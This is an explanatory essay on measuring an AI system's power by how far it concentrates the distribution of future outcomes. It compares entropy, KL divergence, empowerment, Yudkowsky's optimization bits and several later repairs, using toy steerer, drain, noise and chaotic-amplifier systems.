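# Measuring an AI system's power by how far it concentrates the distribution of future outcomes

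## Outcome distributions, the measures of information, and four test systems

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, a system's power usually means its capacity to bring about some futures rather than others. One family of proposals measures that capacity with probabilities. A powerful agent makes some otherwise rare outcomes likely, so its presence should leave fewer outcomes with any real chance of happening, and the size of that reduction should indicate how powerful the agent is. For example, when a strong chess engine plays a beginner, almost anyone can predict that the engine will win, even though hardly anyone can predict its moves.

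The idea is older than the AI literature. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, credits the political scientist James March with the view that greater power is a greater ability to restrict outcomes. March pictured two people's choices as the rows and columns of a table of outcomes, and gave more influence to the person whose choice left fewer outcomes possible. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, asked how small a target an agent hits within the space of possible outcomes. The research group Dovetail, in its wiki page *Optimization*, describes optimization as steering the future into a smaller region of the possible states.

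A drainpipe also narrows the distribution of outcomes. Rain lands anywhere on a roof and leaves at one corner of the house, yet nobody thinks the drainpipe is powerful. A riot or a storm changes a town's future a great deal, but it makes that future less certain. A measure based on narrowing alone therefore seems to overrate the drainpipe, and it is not obvious how it should score the riot or storm. Settling either case requires exact definitions.

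### Outcomes and the default

The outcome space is the set of end states, or whole histories, that might occur. An outcome distribution gives the probability of each, given a particular system and its actions. The choice of which differences between states count as different outcomes is called the coarse-graining. For example, a gambler would treat two chess games that end in checkmate on different squares as the same outcome, while a historian of the game would treat them as different outcomes.

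The measured concentration depends on which outcomes the observer distinguishes. Suppose there are eight outcomes, numbered 0 to 7 and equally likely by default, and a machine picks at random among 0, 2, 4 and 6. An observer who tells all eight apart sees the number of possible outcomes halve. One who records only odd or even has no uncertainty left, and one who records only whether the number is below 4 sees no change. In physics, *Classical dynamical coarse-grained entropy* (2019) likewise treats entropy as a description of what an observer with limited measurements can know about a system.

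Describing the system in perfect detail does not remove the problem. Classical mechanics preserves the fine-grained entropy of an isolated system, so when a ball settles at the bottom of a valley, heat transfers the uncertainty about its position to the molecules of the ground. An observer who included every molecule in the description would measure no narrowing of the overall distribution.

The distribution must also be narrower than a default, or baseline, which is the outcome distribution expected if the system were absent or took a stated null action. Dahl's definition of power in *The Concept of Power* (1957) already includes a default. A's power over B is the probability that B does something when A acts, minus the probability that B does it when A does not. If the US Senate raises taxes with probability 0.4 after a presidential television appeal and 0.1 without one, the president's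 power over the Senate in this case is 0.3. Dahl also imagined standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. They all comply, but he has no power over them because they would have kept to the right anyway, whereas a policeman who diverts traffic from its usual course does have power.

The null action may be easy to name for a robot. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) suggests a reference agent that never interferes, so that the environment runs its default course. It is much less clear what "absent" would mean for a feature of the landscape. Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, imagines space probes that land on a planet under thick fog, roll into craters and end up in clusters. This will greatly surprise someone who expected the probes to stay where they landed, but not someone with a map of the craters. Altair's other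 example is a rocket that carries samples back to Earth. Its default might spread the samples evenly over all the space between the two planets, only over the outcomes that release the same amount of energy, or only over orbits that have that energy and pass through the launch site. Altair concludes that the choice of default depends on what one wants to measure against. The more the default already takes into account about the system, the less optimization remains to measure.

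### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution leaves its observer. Baez (2024), in *What Is Entropy?*, explains it as the information we do not have about a situation but could in principle learn. For outcomes x with probabilities p(x), the formula is

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Eight equally likely outcomes have 3 bits, since three yes-or-no questions are enough to single one out. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, and a certain outcome has none.

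Concentration is the entropy of the default distribution minus the entropy of the distribution the system produces. Turning a fair coin into one that lands on the same side nine times in ten is a concentration of 0.53 bits.

Concentration compares how spread out two distributions are and ignores where they lie. Suppose a town is quiet on nine nights in ten, and then a gang arrives and the town is quiet on only one night in ten. Both distributions have an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the concentration is zero, although life in the town has changed completely. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does register the change. Where P is the distribution that the system produces and Q is the default,

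D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)].

For the town and the gang, the KL divergence is 2.54 bits. If riots instead make every night equally likely to be quiet or unquiet, the concentration is −0.53 bits because the future has become less predictable, while the KL divergence is +0.74 bits. KL divergence is never negative, so it measures how far a system has moved the distribution, not whether the system narrowed it. It is also asymmetric. Going from a fair coin to certain heads gives 1 bit, but the reverse gives infinity because tails had zero probability in the default. With a uniform default over N outcomes, KL divergence and concentration both equal log₂ N − H(P).

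Mutual information concerns two variables at once. It is the number of bits that one tells about the other, on average:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. Let somebody set a light switch by tossing a coin. If the lamp always follows the switch, the mutual information between them is 1 bit. If an electrician has disconnected the switch, it is zero. If the lamp does the opposite of what it should one time in ten, it is 0.53 bits. Dahl reached the zero case without information theory: where the response is as likely without the act as with it, no power relation exists, and Dahl equated this with statistical independence.

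Mutual information is symmetric, so it alone cannot show whether the switch drives the lamp or some third thing drives both. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) therefore computes it from interventions, in which someone sets X, overriding whatever would normally determine it, and records what happens to Y.

### What a system does and what it could do

If the householder leaves the switch on permanently, the mutual information between switch and lamp drops to zero, because an input that never varies has no uncertainty for the lamp's state to reduce. The wiring still works and the householder still controls the lamp in the ordinary sense, but the record of switch and lamp shows no evidence of that control.

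A system's actual influence is the effect it has under its actual policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions. Its potential influence covers the effects it could have by choosing differently. Riker made nearly the same distinction in calling power "potential cause", where power is the ability to exercise influence and cause is the exercise of it. Concentration measures actual influence because it is computed from the outcomes of one policy. Empowerment measures potential influence. It is the largest mutual information that an agent could create between its actions and later states (a channel capacity), and Salge and colleagues stress that the agent need not exert any of this influence.

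Measures of actual and potential influence can't substitute for each other. An army in its barracks may not have concentrated the distribution of outcomes yet, so a measure of actual influence will put it close to zero until it marches. A measure of potential influence avoids that mistake but needs a model of actions that nobody has taken, and errors in the model directly affect the score.

### Four systems with eight outcomes

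Four small systems make the problem with the drainpipe and the storm precise. Each has the same eight outcomes, numbered 0 to 7, and a uniform default distribution, which has 3 bits of entropy. Each receives a command k, also a number from 0 to 7, from an operator, who could be a person or the part of an AI system that makes its decisions.

The test systems include a command because of a distinction Flint (2020) draws in *The ground of optimization*. Flint counts a ball in a valley as an optimizing system, since it reaches the bottom from many starting points, even if somebody pushes it on the way. A robot that moves a vase to a chosen spot differs from the ball in what Flint calls retargetability. A microscopic change to the robot's memory sends the vase somewhere else, whereas no microscopic change to the ball will generally make it roll to a different place. Trees fall in between, because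 a tree would need new genetic code in all its cells at once to grow leaves of another shape. Changing the command in the test systems corresponds to changing the robot's memory.

Given command k, the steerer produces outcome k with certainty, so each of the eight commands has its own outcome. The drain produces outcome 0 whatever the command. The noise source produces all eight outcomes with equal probability, whatever the command.

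The amplifier is a chaotic process, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. Flint gives the example of billiard balls in rapid motion. If one ball is moved a few inches, the balls will probably come to rest in very different positions. The doubling map does the same with a single number between 0 and 1. At each step it doubles the number and drops any whole part, x → 2x mod 1. In binary, this moves every digit one place to the left and discards the digit that crosses the point, so 0.1011 becomes 0.011 and then 0.11. Each step brings the next digit to the front, so digits that were once too small to matter eventually become the leading ones.

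The operator acts once, before the process starts, by adding a nudge of k·2^−(n+3) to the starting number and wrapping round to 0 if the sum passes 1. Then n doublings follow. They multiply the nudge by 2^n, which leaves k/8. The outcome is the number from 0 to 7 that the first three binary digits spell at the end, and adding k/8 raises that number by k, with 7 followed by 0. Without a nudge the three digits would have spelled some number s, the offset, which was there from the beginning in digits n+1 to n+3 of the starting number. So the rule for the amplifier is

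outcome = (s + k) mod 8.

A case with two doublings can be checked by hand. If the starting point is 0.6875, or 0.10110 in binary, two doublings give 0.110. The digits 110 are 6 in binary, so the offset is 6. The command k = 3 adds 3/32, which moves the start to 0.78125, or 0.11001 in binary. Two doublings now give 0.001, whose digits are 1 in binary, and this matches 6 + 3 modulo 8. With twenty doublings, the largest nudge the operator needs is less than a millionth.

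If the starting number is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the offset is equally likely to be any of the eight values. With twenty doublings, an operator who has measured the first twenty binary digits of the starting number still knows nothing about the offset.

### The scores for plain concentration

Suppose the operator has one fixed aim and always pursues it. The concentration of each system then follows from the definitions.

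| System | Outcome | Entropy of the outcomes (bits) | Concentration (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerer, fixed aim | the aim | 0 | 3 |
| Drain | always 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Noise source | any of the eight, equally likely | 3 | 0 |
| Amplifier, offset hidden | (s + k) mod 8, with s unknown | 3 | 0 |
| Amplifier, offset read | the aim | 0 | 3 |

The amplifier appears twice because its score depends on what the operator knows. While the offset is hidden, every command leaves all eight outcomes equally likely. From the same starting number, a different command would have led to a different outcome, but the operator cannot tell which command leads to which outcome.

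An operator who can read the offset s can cancel it and reach outcome g by choosing the command (g − s) mod 8. With an offset of 6 and a target of 1, the command is 3, as in the worked case. An operator who reads only the first of the offset's three digits can confine the outcome to four values, a concentration of 1 bit, and reading two digits gives 2 bits. The doubling map is the same in all these cases, so the score depends on the operator as well as the process.

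The noise source scores zero partly because the default is uniform and so already has the highest entropy that eight outcomes allow. With a more orderly default, the same noise source resembles the riot. If the default gives one outcome a probability of 93% and the other seven 1% each, its entropy is 0.56 bits, and the noise source has a concentration of −2.44 bits. The noise source's KL divergence from that default is 2.83 bits, a little less than the steerer and the drain score against the uniform default. A measure that rewards any departure from the default can therefore rate pure noise highly.

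The steerer and the drain both score 3 bits. When the steerer is aimed at outcome 0, its outcome distribution is identical to the drain's, so no measure computed only from that distribution and the default, including KL divergence, can distinguish them. If an operator sends the steerer random commands, its outcome distribution is identical to the noise source's, so these measures can't distinguish those two either. The systems differ in how the outcome would have changed under a different command.

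The drain's 3 bits are reasonable as a measure of optimization. When a reader objected that a solar flare would count as an optimizer under these definitions, Altair accepted the point, treating optimization as a broad category that includes balls rolling into basins, and agents as a narrower and more dangerous class within it. The 3 bits are much harder to defend as a measure of power, because nobody who has the drain can use it to get anything except outcome 0.

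A measure of power should therefore give the drain a low score, even though the drain narrows the outcomes as far as possible. It should also give low scores to the noise source and to the chaotic amplifier while its offset is hidden.

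## Yudkowsky's bits of optimization and the attempts to repair them

Concentration shows how far a system narrows the range of outcomes, but it ignores whether anyone wanted the outcome that resulted. Yudkowsky's measure adds a preference ordering, which ranks the outcomes from worst to best and may contain ties. The score then depends on how likely the world was, by default, to turn out at least this well. For an outcome x it is

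OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome ranked at least as high as x),

where P is the default distribution. Suppose somebody gets the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the default probability is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome scores 3 bits and the worst scores 0. To score a policy, one averages over the outcomes it might lead to. The same "at least as good" set appears outside AI in *Assessing, testing and estimating the amount of fine-tuning* (2022), which applies it to search algorithms and to physical constants that permit life.

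In its simplest form, *Measuring Optimization Power* counts the outcomes at least as good as the actual one and divides by the total number of outcomes. MacDermott and Oldenziel (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, weight outcomes by their default probabilities instead. A reader's joke shows why this matters. If a preference ordering ranks "the laws of physics hold" first and a vast number of ways of breaking them below it, counting gives any ordinary afternoon a very high optimization score, while default probabilities give it zero because the laws of physics were going to hold anyway.

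The ordering also partly coarse-grains the outcomes, since those that tie count as equally good. Altair gives the example of someone who flips three coins and cares only about the number of heads. Three heads score 3 bits, while two heads score 1 bit because half of the eight possible sequences have at least two. Yudkowsky uses this to reconcile optimization with the second law of thermodynamics. If a switch in an unknown position determines whether the world survives, forcing it to the safe position removes one bit of uncertainty about the switch and adds at least one elsewhere, perhaps in a photon of waste heat. Nobody cares about the photon, so entropy relative to the ordering has fallen. The same reasoning would let an observer ignore the warmed molecules under a ball that has settled in a valley.

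The first commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* wrote that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals, and asked how intelligence differed from these. Yudkowsky answered that he had never meant raw bits in one domain to equal intelligence. The comment is encouraging for anyone who wants to measure power, because it suggests that the bits reflect wealth and power as well as intelligence.

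### Scores for the test systems

A steerer whose operator always asks for the top-ranked outcome scores 3 bits. The drain also scores 3 bits if the ordering puts outcome 0 first, but 0 bits if it puts outcome 0 last. The noise source averages 1.09 bits because it reaches each rank equally often. The amplifier also averages 1.09 bits while its offset is hidden, but scores 3 bits once the operator can read the offset.

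So a process that nobody can influence can average more than a bit. The average depends on how finely the observer divides the outcomes. It is 0.5 bits with two equally likely outcomes and approaches 1.44 bits as their number grows. Altair similarly remarks in a footnote that the "default" amount of optimization is in some sense one bit, the score of the median state. Altair prefers to measure the change between two states by subtracting the earlier score from the later one, so that a system moving from one random state to another averages zero.

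Subtracting a starting score still leaves the bias towards variance. From worst to best, the eight outcomes score 0, 0.19, 0.42, 0.68, 1, 1.42, 2 and 3 bits, with larger steps towards the top. A machine that tosses a coin to deliver either the best or the worst outcome therefore averages 1.5 bits, while one that reliably delivers the third-best outcome scores only 1.42. Most people would rather own the second machine, and would probably also call it the better optimizer.

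### Orderings chosen after the fact

The drain's score depends entirely on who writes the preference ordering, and when. If someone flips a coin thirty times and then writes an ordering that puts the resulting sequence at the top, the coin scores 30 bits. Herrmann and colleagues (2022) make the same complaint about the theory of rational choice in *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization*, where a rock is a perfect maximizer if its strongest preference is to stay where it is. Scoring a system against every possible goal and keeping the highest score fails in the same way. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) observed that everyone would then be found to want the laws of physics obeyed, and to be succeeding perfectly.

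Yudkowsky anticipated the problem and answered it with description length. He treats the claim that a mind wants something as a message about its goal and its power, which must shorten the description of what happens by more than the message's own length. Naming the jumble as the goal takes 30 bits and saves only 30, so it fails the test. A coin that always lands heads does better, because the short message "it wants heads" shortens the description of every flip. Yudkowsky therefore also requires that no description without goals work as well, which rules out the coin because "it always lands heads" predicts the same flips. Describing a system in terms of goals is useful when observers can't predict its intermediate steps after a disturbance but can still predict a narrow final result.

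The drain is like a coin that always lands heads, so this test would dismiss it. But the test would also dismiss the steerer, because "the outcome is the command" is an equally short and complete explanation. A goal helps only to explain why the operator chose those commands. The test is also only a way to choose between explanations, so someone who has already settled on an ordering of outcomes will still compute 3 bits for the drain.

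The score alone also cannot establish whether a result is evidence for an optimizer. Much like a p-value, it gives only the probability of doing this well *or better* without an optimizer, whereas the evidence depends on how probable the actual result is both with and without one. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined knowing in advance that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result would then count against an optimizer, even though chance produces something at least that good only once in 1,024 tries.

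Altair's *Draft: Detecting optimization* treats the ordering as an input, so any ordering yields a number. This position is consistent, but it means that a score carries no information about a system until somebody justifies the ordering, preferably before looking at the result.

### Rankings or utilities

A ranking contains no information about how much better one outcome is than another. *How to measure optimisation power* objects that the bits measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. It argues that we need not fear an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. A reader replied that this was a virtue of the measure, because if half of all solutions already achieve 99% of the possible value, the problem itself, rather than any weakness in the optimizer, limits what another hundred bits of optimization will achieve.

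The bits also don't measure difficulty in the usual sense. Another reader compared subtraction with finding values that make a complicated logical formula true, a problem with no known efficient method. If the two tasks are set up so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, a pocket calculator scores as high as a machine that can solve any such formula. Yudkowsky accepted that the bits leave out effort and thought that impressiveness needed a more complicated definition. Leaving out effort matters less for measuring power than for measuring intelligence, because someone who can bring about a rare outcome by pressing a button is powerful, however little thought it takes.

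Altair defends rankings on principle. Altair defines optimization as a state moving up an ordering, and says the ordering is "emphatically not a utility function" (a function that gives each outcome a number for how good it is). Utilities are for choosing between gambles. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair gave the example of five states, ranked A to E, and a system that starts at C. Anyone choosing between a gamble with a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and another with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E, has to decide how much better E is than D. Agents face such choices, but natural selection and gradient descent (the procedure that trains neural networks by small downhill steps) don't have to, and Altair counts both as optimization.

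Whoever measures the system has to compare gambles, even if the system itself faces none. An agent that reaches the best or the third-best outcome at even odds can't be ranked, from the ordering alone, against one that usually gets the second-best and otherwise the fourth-best. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* uses a comparison of this kind to argue that any uncertain environment calls for numerical values. Yudkowsky's bits can supply them, but ranking agents by their expected number of bits turns the bits into a utility function. Economists would call that function risk-seeking, because its steps grow towards the top of the scale. Oddly, the default distribution determines how risk-seeking it is, whatever the agent actually wants. Dovetail, which builds on orderings, concedes in *Order-theoretic optimization* that comparing how strongly two systems optimize will usually require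 a probability measure or even a utility function.

### Two repairs that use utility

MacDermott and Oldenziel wanted a measure that would give more credit for the second-best outcome of three when it is nearly as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. But utility has no natural unit or zero point. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard theory of rational choice fixes a utility function only up to multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant, like a temperature scale. A measure that changes when the utility function is rescaled in this way depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

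Their first attempt measures every utility relative to that of the worst outcome. It adds up the default expected utility contributed by every outcome at least as good as the achieved one, divides by the total for all outcomes, and takes the negative logarithm. The score no longer depends on the scale of the utilities, but it does depend on the choice of worst outcome. Suppose three outcomes have default probability 1/3 each and utilities 0, 3 and 4. The best outcome contributes 4/7 of the total, which gives 0.81 bits. Adding an outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening changes the best outcome's share to 1,004/3,007 and raises its score to 1.58 bits.

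No sensible measure should change because of an outcome that can't occur. In this example the score rises to almost exactly the figure that Yudkowsky's measure gives, although MacDermott and Oldenziel describe the effect as pushing the score arbitrarily low. The impossible catastrophe is so much worse than the three real outcomes that the differences in utility between them, which the repair was meant to capture, have almost no effect on the score.

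A different route connects utility to coding. Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, starts from the fact that an efficient code gives short descriptions to probable states and long ones to improbable states. Any utility function u can then define a model of the world in which better states are more probable:

M(x) = 2^(α·u(x)) / Z,

where α is any positive number and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Describing state x in the code suited to M takes −log₂ M(x) bits, which equals log₂ Z − α·u(x). The higher the utility, the shorter the description, so maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing the expected description length. Take a builder who wants a house. In the corresponding code, a finished house has a short description and a pile of lumber has a long one, and by building the house the builder makes the world easier to describe.

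If P is the distribution of outcomes that the system produces and M is the preferred model, the expected description length is H(P) + D(P‖M), the entropy of the outcomes plus the KL divergence of P from M. An optimizer can therefore shorten the description by making the world more predictable or by making it more like the preferred model. A measure of concentration alone captures only the first effect.

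Suppose outcome 0 has utility 3, the other seven outcomes have utility 0, and α = 1. The model then gives outcome 0 a probability of 8/15 and each of the others 1/15. A drain that ends at outcome 0 needs 0.91 bits on average. The noise source needs 3.53 bits, of which 3 are entropy. A drain that always ends at outcome 5 has no entropy but needs 3.91 bits, so it does worse than noise by this measure, which is the right ranking for somebody who wants outcome 0.

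MacDermott and Oldenziel point out that the bits in this scheme are just units of utility. The description is 2.625 bits shorter for the drain at outcome 0 than for the noise source, which equals the gain in expected utility. Doubling all the utilities leaves the preferences unchanged but raises the same drain's saving to 5.25 bits. Wentworth's result is therefore a useful translation of expected utility, but it doesn't supply a common unit for comparing optimizers.

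A commenter called localdeity questioned whether shrinking the set of states has much to do with achievement. If a world has 100 bits of possible states and a person dislikes a random quarter of them, satisfying that person completely shrinks the possibilities only to 99.58 bits. Wentworth replied that this figure is correct, because the target is large and easy to hit. The commenter then described a wall of ten rows of ten cubbyholes, and ten heavy rocks. One person wants the rocks along the bottom row and another wants them along the top. Both wishes narrow the possible arrangements equally, but the second takes far more lifting. Wentworth answered that the energy used for lifting could have served other purposes, so a full account would include the rest of the world. That seems right in principle, but it makes the calculation far larger, and the bits for the wall alone remain a poor measure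 of how much work the rearrangement took.

### Six conditions that lead back to expected utility

Later in 2023 MacDermott and Oldenziel approached the problem from the other end and wrote down what a measure based on utility ought to satisfy. It takes a default distribution p, the distribution pₐ that an action produces, and a utility function u. They set six formal conditions:

1. Continuity: small changes in p, pₐ or u never make the score jump.
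2. Invariance under scaling: multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing.
3. Invariance under translation: adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing.
4. Zero for unchanged expected utility: an action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores zero.
5. Strict monotonicity: an action with higher expected utility scores higher.
6. Convex-linearity: somebody who picks between two actions with a weighted coin gets the weighted average of their scores.

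The last condition comes from an analogy with information theory. Entropy is the average of a quantity defined for single outcomes, and they wanted optimization to be the same kind of average. They also had an informal seventh condition, that the measure be interesting and not weird, and in particular that it do more than repeat expected utility.

The six formal conditions rule that out. Hold p and u fixed. By convex-linearity, the score of an action is the average, under pₐ, of some number f(x) attached to each outcome. Strict monotonicity then requires that the average of f rank all gambles exactly as expected utility ranks them. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, two functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only in scale and zero point, so f = a·u + b with a positive. The default itself must score zero, which fixes b at −a times the default expected utility. What remains is

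score = a(p, u) × [expected utility under pₐ − expected utility under p].

The two invariance conditions and continuity restrict only the factor a, which must halve when all the utilities double and must vary continuously. The factor can't depend on the action, so for a given default and goal, every measure that meets the six conditions gives the gain in expected utility in some unit.

A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* had already suggested setting the factor *a* to one divided by the standard deviation of utility under the default. The score is then the number of standard deviations by which expected utility improves. MacDermott and Oldenziel say a subtler factor might still produce something interesting, but they call their theorem moderately strong evidence against that possibility.

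Yudkowsky's measure meets the two invariance conditions and convex-linearity but fails the other three conditions. It is discontinuous because the score for the best of eight outcomes drops suddenly from 3 bits to 2 when the second-best improves enough to tie with it. It gives zero only to a policy that always produces the worst outcome, so the default usually scores above zero. MacDermott and Oldenziel show that it fails strict monotonicity using the three equally likely outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4. A sure 3 scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. A coin toss between 0 and 4 has a lower expected utility, 2, but scores higher, at half of log₂ 3, or 0.79 bits.

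Yudkowsky's measure also gives the default a higher score, 0.72 bits, than the sure 3, although the default's expected utility is only 2.33. Somebody who gives up the default for a guaranteed improvement therefore counts as having done less optimizing than somebody who leaves things alone. Measured in standard deviations, the sure 3 scores +0.39 and the coin toss, which has a lower expected utility than the default, scores −0.20.

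Whether this refutes the measure depends on what the measure is for. One reader asked why robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it should take less optimization than getting a menial job, just because the job pays better. On that view, the measure should track how hard an outcome is to achieve, and conditions 4 and 5 are mistakes. The reply was that people may want to credit only useful optimization. But even a measure of difficulty should not credit luck, and the coin toss between 0 and 4 is pure luck.

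### Garrabrant's least disturbance

The researcher Scott Garrabrant suggested keeping the first five conditions and giving up convex-linearity. The proposal begins with disturbance, meaning how far an action moves the outcome distribution, whether for better or worse. KL divergence can measure that. The amount of optimization is then the *least* disturbance that would have done as well:

OP⁺ = the minimum of D(p‖p′) over all distributions p′ whose expected utility is at least that of pₐ.

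Suppose a machine produces a wanted outcome with probability 90%, against a default of one in eight, and the other seven outcomes are all equally worthless. The cheapest equally good distribution gives the wanted outcome 90% and divides the remaining 10% evenly. Its score is

(1/8) log₂(0.125/0.9) + (7/8) log₂(0.125/0.0143) = 2.38 bits.

If the machine's failures all end at outcome 5, the score is still 2.38 bits, because concentrating the failures did nothing to advance the goal. The idea is attractive because it gives no credit for effects that don't serve the goal, such as those of a riot that changes everything in a town and improves nothing.

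An action that lowers expected utility gets a negative score. The size of the score is the minimum of D(pₐ‖p′) over distributions p′ at least as good as the default, which is roughly the effort needed to repair the damage.

KL divergence is asymmetric, and in the published formula the default comes first. Swapping the two distributions changes the 90% case only slightly, to 2.25 bits. For near-certain success the two directions part company:

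| Chance of the wanted outcome | Published direction, D(p‖p′) | Reversed, D(p′‖p) |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (the default) | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 90% | 2.38 bits | 2.25 bits |
| 99% | 5.27 bits | 2.89 bits |
| 99.9% | 8.18 bits | 2.99 bits |
| 100% | infinite | 3 bits |

In the published direction, each tenfold cut in the failure rate adds about 2.9 bits, without limit. That might suit an engineer, since 99.9% reliability is much harder to achieve than 99%, but it is awkward in a general measure. Every system that succeeds with certainty scores infinity, even a trivial one, and a thousand trials without a failure aren't enough to tell a very high score from an infinite one. In the reversed direction, the score rises only to the 3 bits of plain concentration. The distribution with the lowest score for a given expected utility is always the default distribution with each probability multiplied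 by an exponential function of utility. The "Boltzmann optimizer" in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) follows the same pattern. It leaves the initial distribution unchanged at power zero and moves more probability to higher-valued states as its power increases. That scale isn't a common unit either, since the same paper allows another optimizer to jump straight to the best state at any power above zero.

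Garrabrant's score isn't convex-linear, so the score of a mixture can differ from the average of the scores being mixed. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin to decide whether to leave the default alone or use the 90% machine, which scores 2.38 bits. A convex-linear score would be half of that, or 1.19 bits. Garrabrant's score for the combined 51.25% chance of success is only 0.48 bits. The score also applies to a whole distribution and can't be divided among its outcomes, so it can't measure how much optimization went into a single game of chess.

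The test systems show how much the repairs achieve. Give the eight outcomes equally spaced utilities from 0 to 7, and let the steerer's operator always ask for the best:

| System | Yudkowsky (bits) | Gain in standard deviations | Garrabrant, published direction (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerer | 3 | 1.53 | infinite |
| Drain to the best outcome | 3 | 1.53 | infinite |
| Drain to the worst outcome | 0 | −1.53 | −1 |
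| Noise source | 1.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Amplifier, offset hidden | 1.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Amplifier, offset read | 3 | 1.53 | infinite |

Both newer measures correct the scores of the noise source and the amplifier with a hidden offset. Neither distinguishes the steerer from a drain that happens to lead to the right place, because their outcome distributions are identical. Dovetail, like Altair, accepts this for optimization, and its *Defining optimization* counts simple attractors (states that a system settles into from many starting points) as optimizers, though uninteresting ones. Measuring power would require at least changing the goal and checking whether the system still succeeds. The steerer would get the same score for all eight goals, while the drain would get that score for only one.

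### Where the default comes from

All these measures also need a default, which was readily available in the test systems. Demski (2023) argues in *Meaning and Agency* that in real cases it may be impossible to construct a default without already knowing where the agents are. He uses Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict a single turn but is sure of arriving. Scoring the friend means comparing the arrival with a default in which the car turns at random at each junction.

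However, nobody believes in that default. The visitor knows the driver is competent, and so expects both random-looking turns and a timely arrival. To build the default, the visitor has to ignore the driver's competence but keep everything else they know about cars and streets. A person can do this easily enough, but Demski suspects that a written procedure would need an "agency detector" to decide what to ignore. He concludes that the measure can be used to check a suspected agent after the fact, but not to find agents in the first place.

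A commenter replied that people do this kind of subtraction all the time and get meaningful results. For example, someone who climbs a hill expecting forest and sees a grid of suburban houses recognizes optimization at once, and someone who admires a friend's competence can imagine a typical person in the same situation. The commenter also proposed averaging over all the paths the world might take, so that the suspected optimizer barely affects the average and nobody has to remove it. Demski agreed that people can do this but doubted that a satisfying mathematical version existed, particularly one that didn't rely on an agent detector.

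Demski's own definition doesn't use the default. One set of beliefs "endorses" another on some question if someone who held the first would adopt the second's answer on learning it. For example, Alice, who hasn't seen how a coin landed, endorses Bob, who has. Extending endorsement from beliefs to choices gives a way to recognize an agent, as something whose decisions one would rather follow than one's own. But this doesn't give a measurement in bits, and a reader objected that children are obviously agents even though adults do almost everything better.

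Demski's objection matters less for measuring power than for finding agents. A company measuring its AI system's influence already knows where the system is. But it still has to decide what would have happened without the system, including who else would have done the work.

Herrmann and colleagues raise a related puzzle about the word "narrow". In *The ground of optimization*, an optimizing system moves towards a *small* set of target configurations. If "small" means improbable, a strong optimizer fails the requirement, because its presence makes the target probable. The natural answer is that the target would be improbable without the optimizer. Herrmann and colleagues accept this answer when an observer is unsure whether an agent is present, because the observer's beliefs then already include a distribution over outcomes without the agent. If the agent is certain to be present, someone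 has to invent that distribution.

A commenter suggested avoiding the puzzle by using entropy, but Herrmann replied that entropy requires the same choice when outcomes are continuous. Suppose a machine cuts square tiles with sides of up to one metre, and its owner wants sides of at least half a metre. If all side lengths are equally likely by default, the target has probability 1/2, and hitting it counts as 1 bit. If all areas are equally likely instead, the target has probability 3/4, and hitting it counts as 0.42 bits. Somebody therefore has to choose whether to describe the tiles by side length or by area.

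The most general complaint is that the measure describes the observer's beliefs rather than the system. *Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* observes that a good enough predictor would not have been surprised by the success of Tesla and SpaceX, and asks whether optimization exists in the world or only in people's models of it. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* similarly objected that an optimization algorithm would seem to become less of an optimizer if you wrote it yourself and so knew where it would end up.

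Altair answered that the relevant surprise is how unexpected the result would be without the optimizer. Somebody who knows the algorithm perfectly will not be surprised by its result, but can still work this out. Another reply used a robot that tidies a room. Suppose its owner thinks the room would have only a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot. When the robot tidies the room, it scores 11 bits, none of which come from doubt about the robot. The score goes up if the owner becomes more certain that the room would have stayed untidy.

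More knowledge therefore need not drive the score towards zero, but the score still depends on somebody's model of a world that didn't happen. A critic in the same discussion complained that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and that working out how much harder is most of what the measure was supposed to do. The defenders of the robot example proposed running a controlled experiment instead of imagining the default outcome. The experimenter would set up the messy room and record what happens with the robot, then set it up again and record what happens without it. A single pair of trials won't produce a probability, and if the room stays untidy in every control trial, the estimated default probability of a tidy room is zero and the score is infinite. The experimenter has to vary the starting conditions and decide which variations are realistic. But anyone can inspect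 those decisions and repeat the trials, which nobody can do with an observer's private expectations.

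## Comparing a trained policy's outcomes with a default

Running a trial with and without a system is much easier inside a computer, where an experimenter can replay the same starting conditions many times and swap one action for another. In March and April 2024, Bostock did this with very small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The post on the experiment, *Measuring Learned Optimization in Small Transformer Models*, appeared on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, as part of *Independent AI Research*, a series that began in 2021 (Bostock, 2021).

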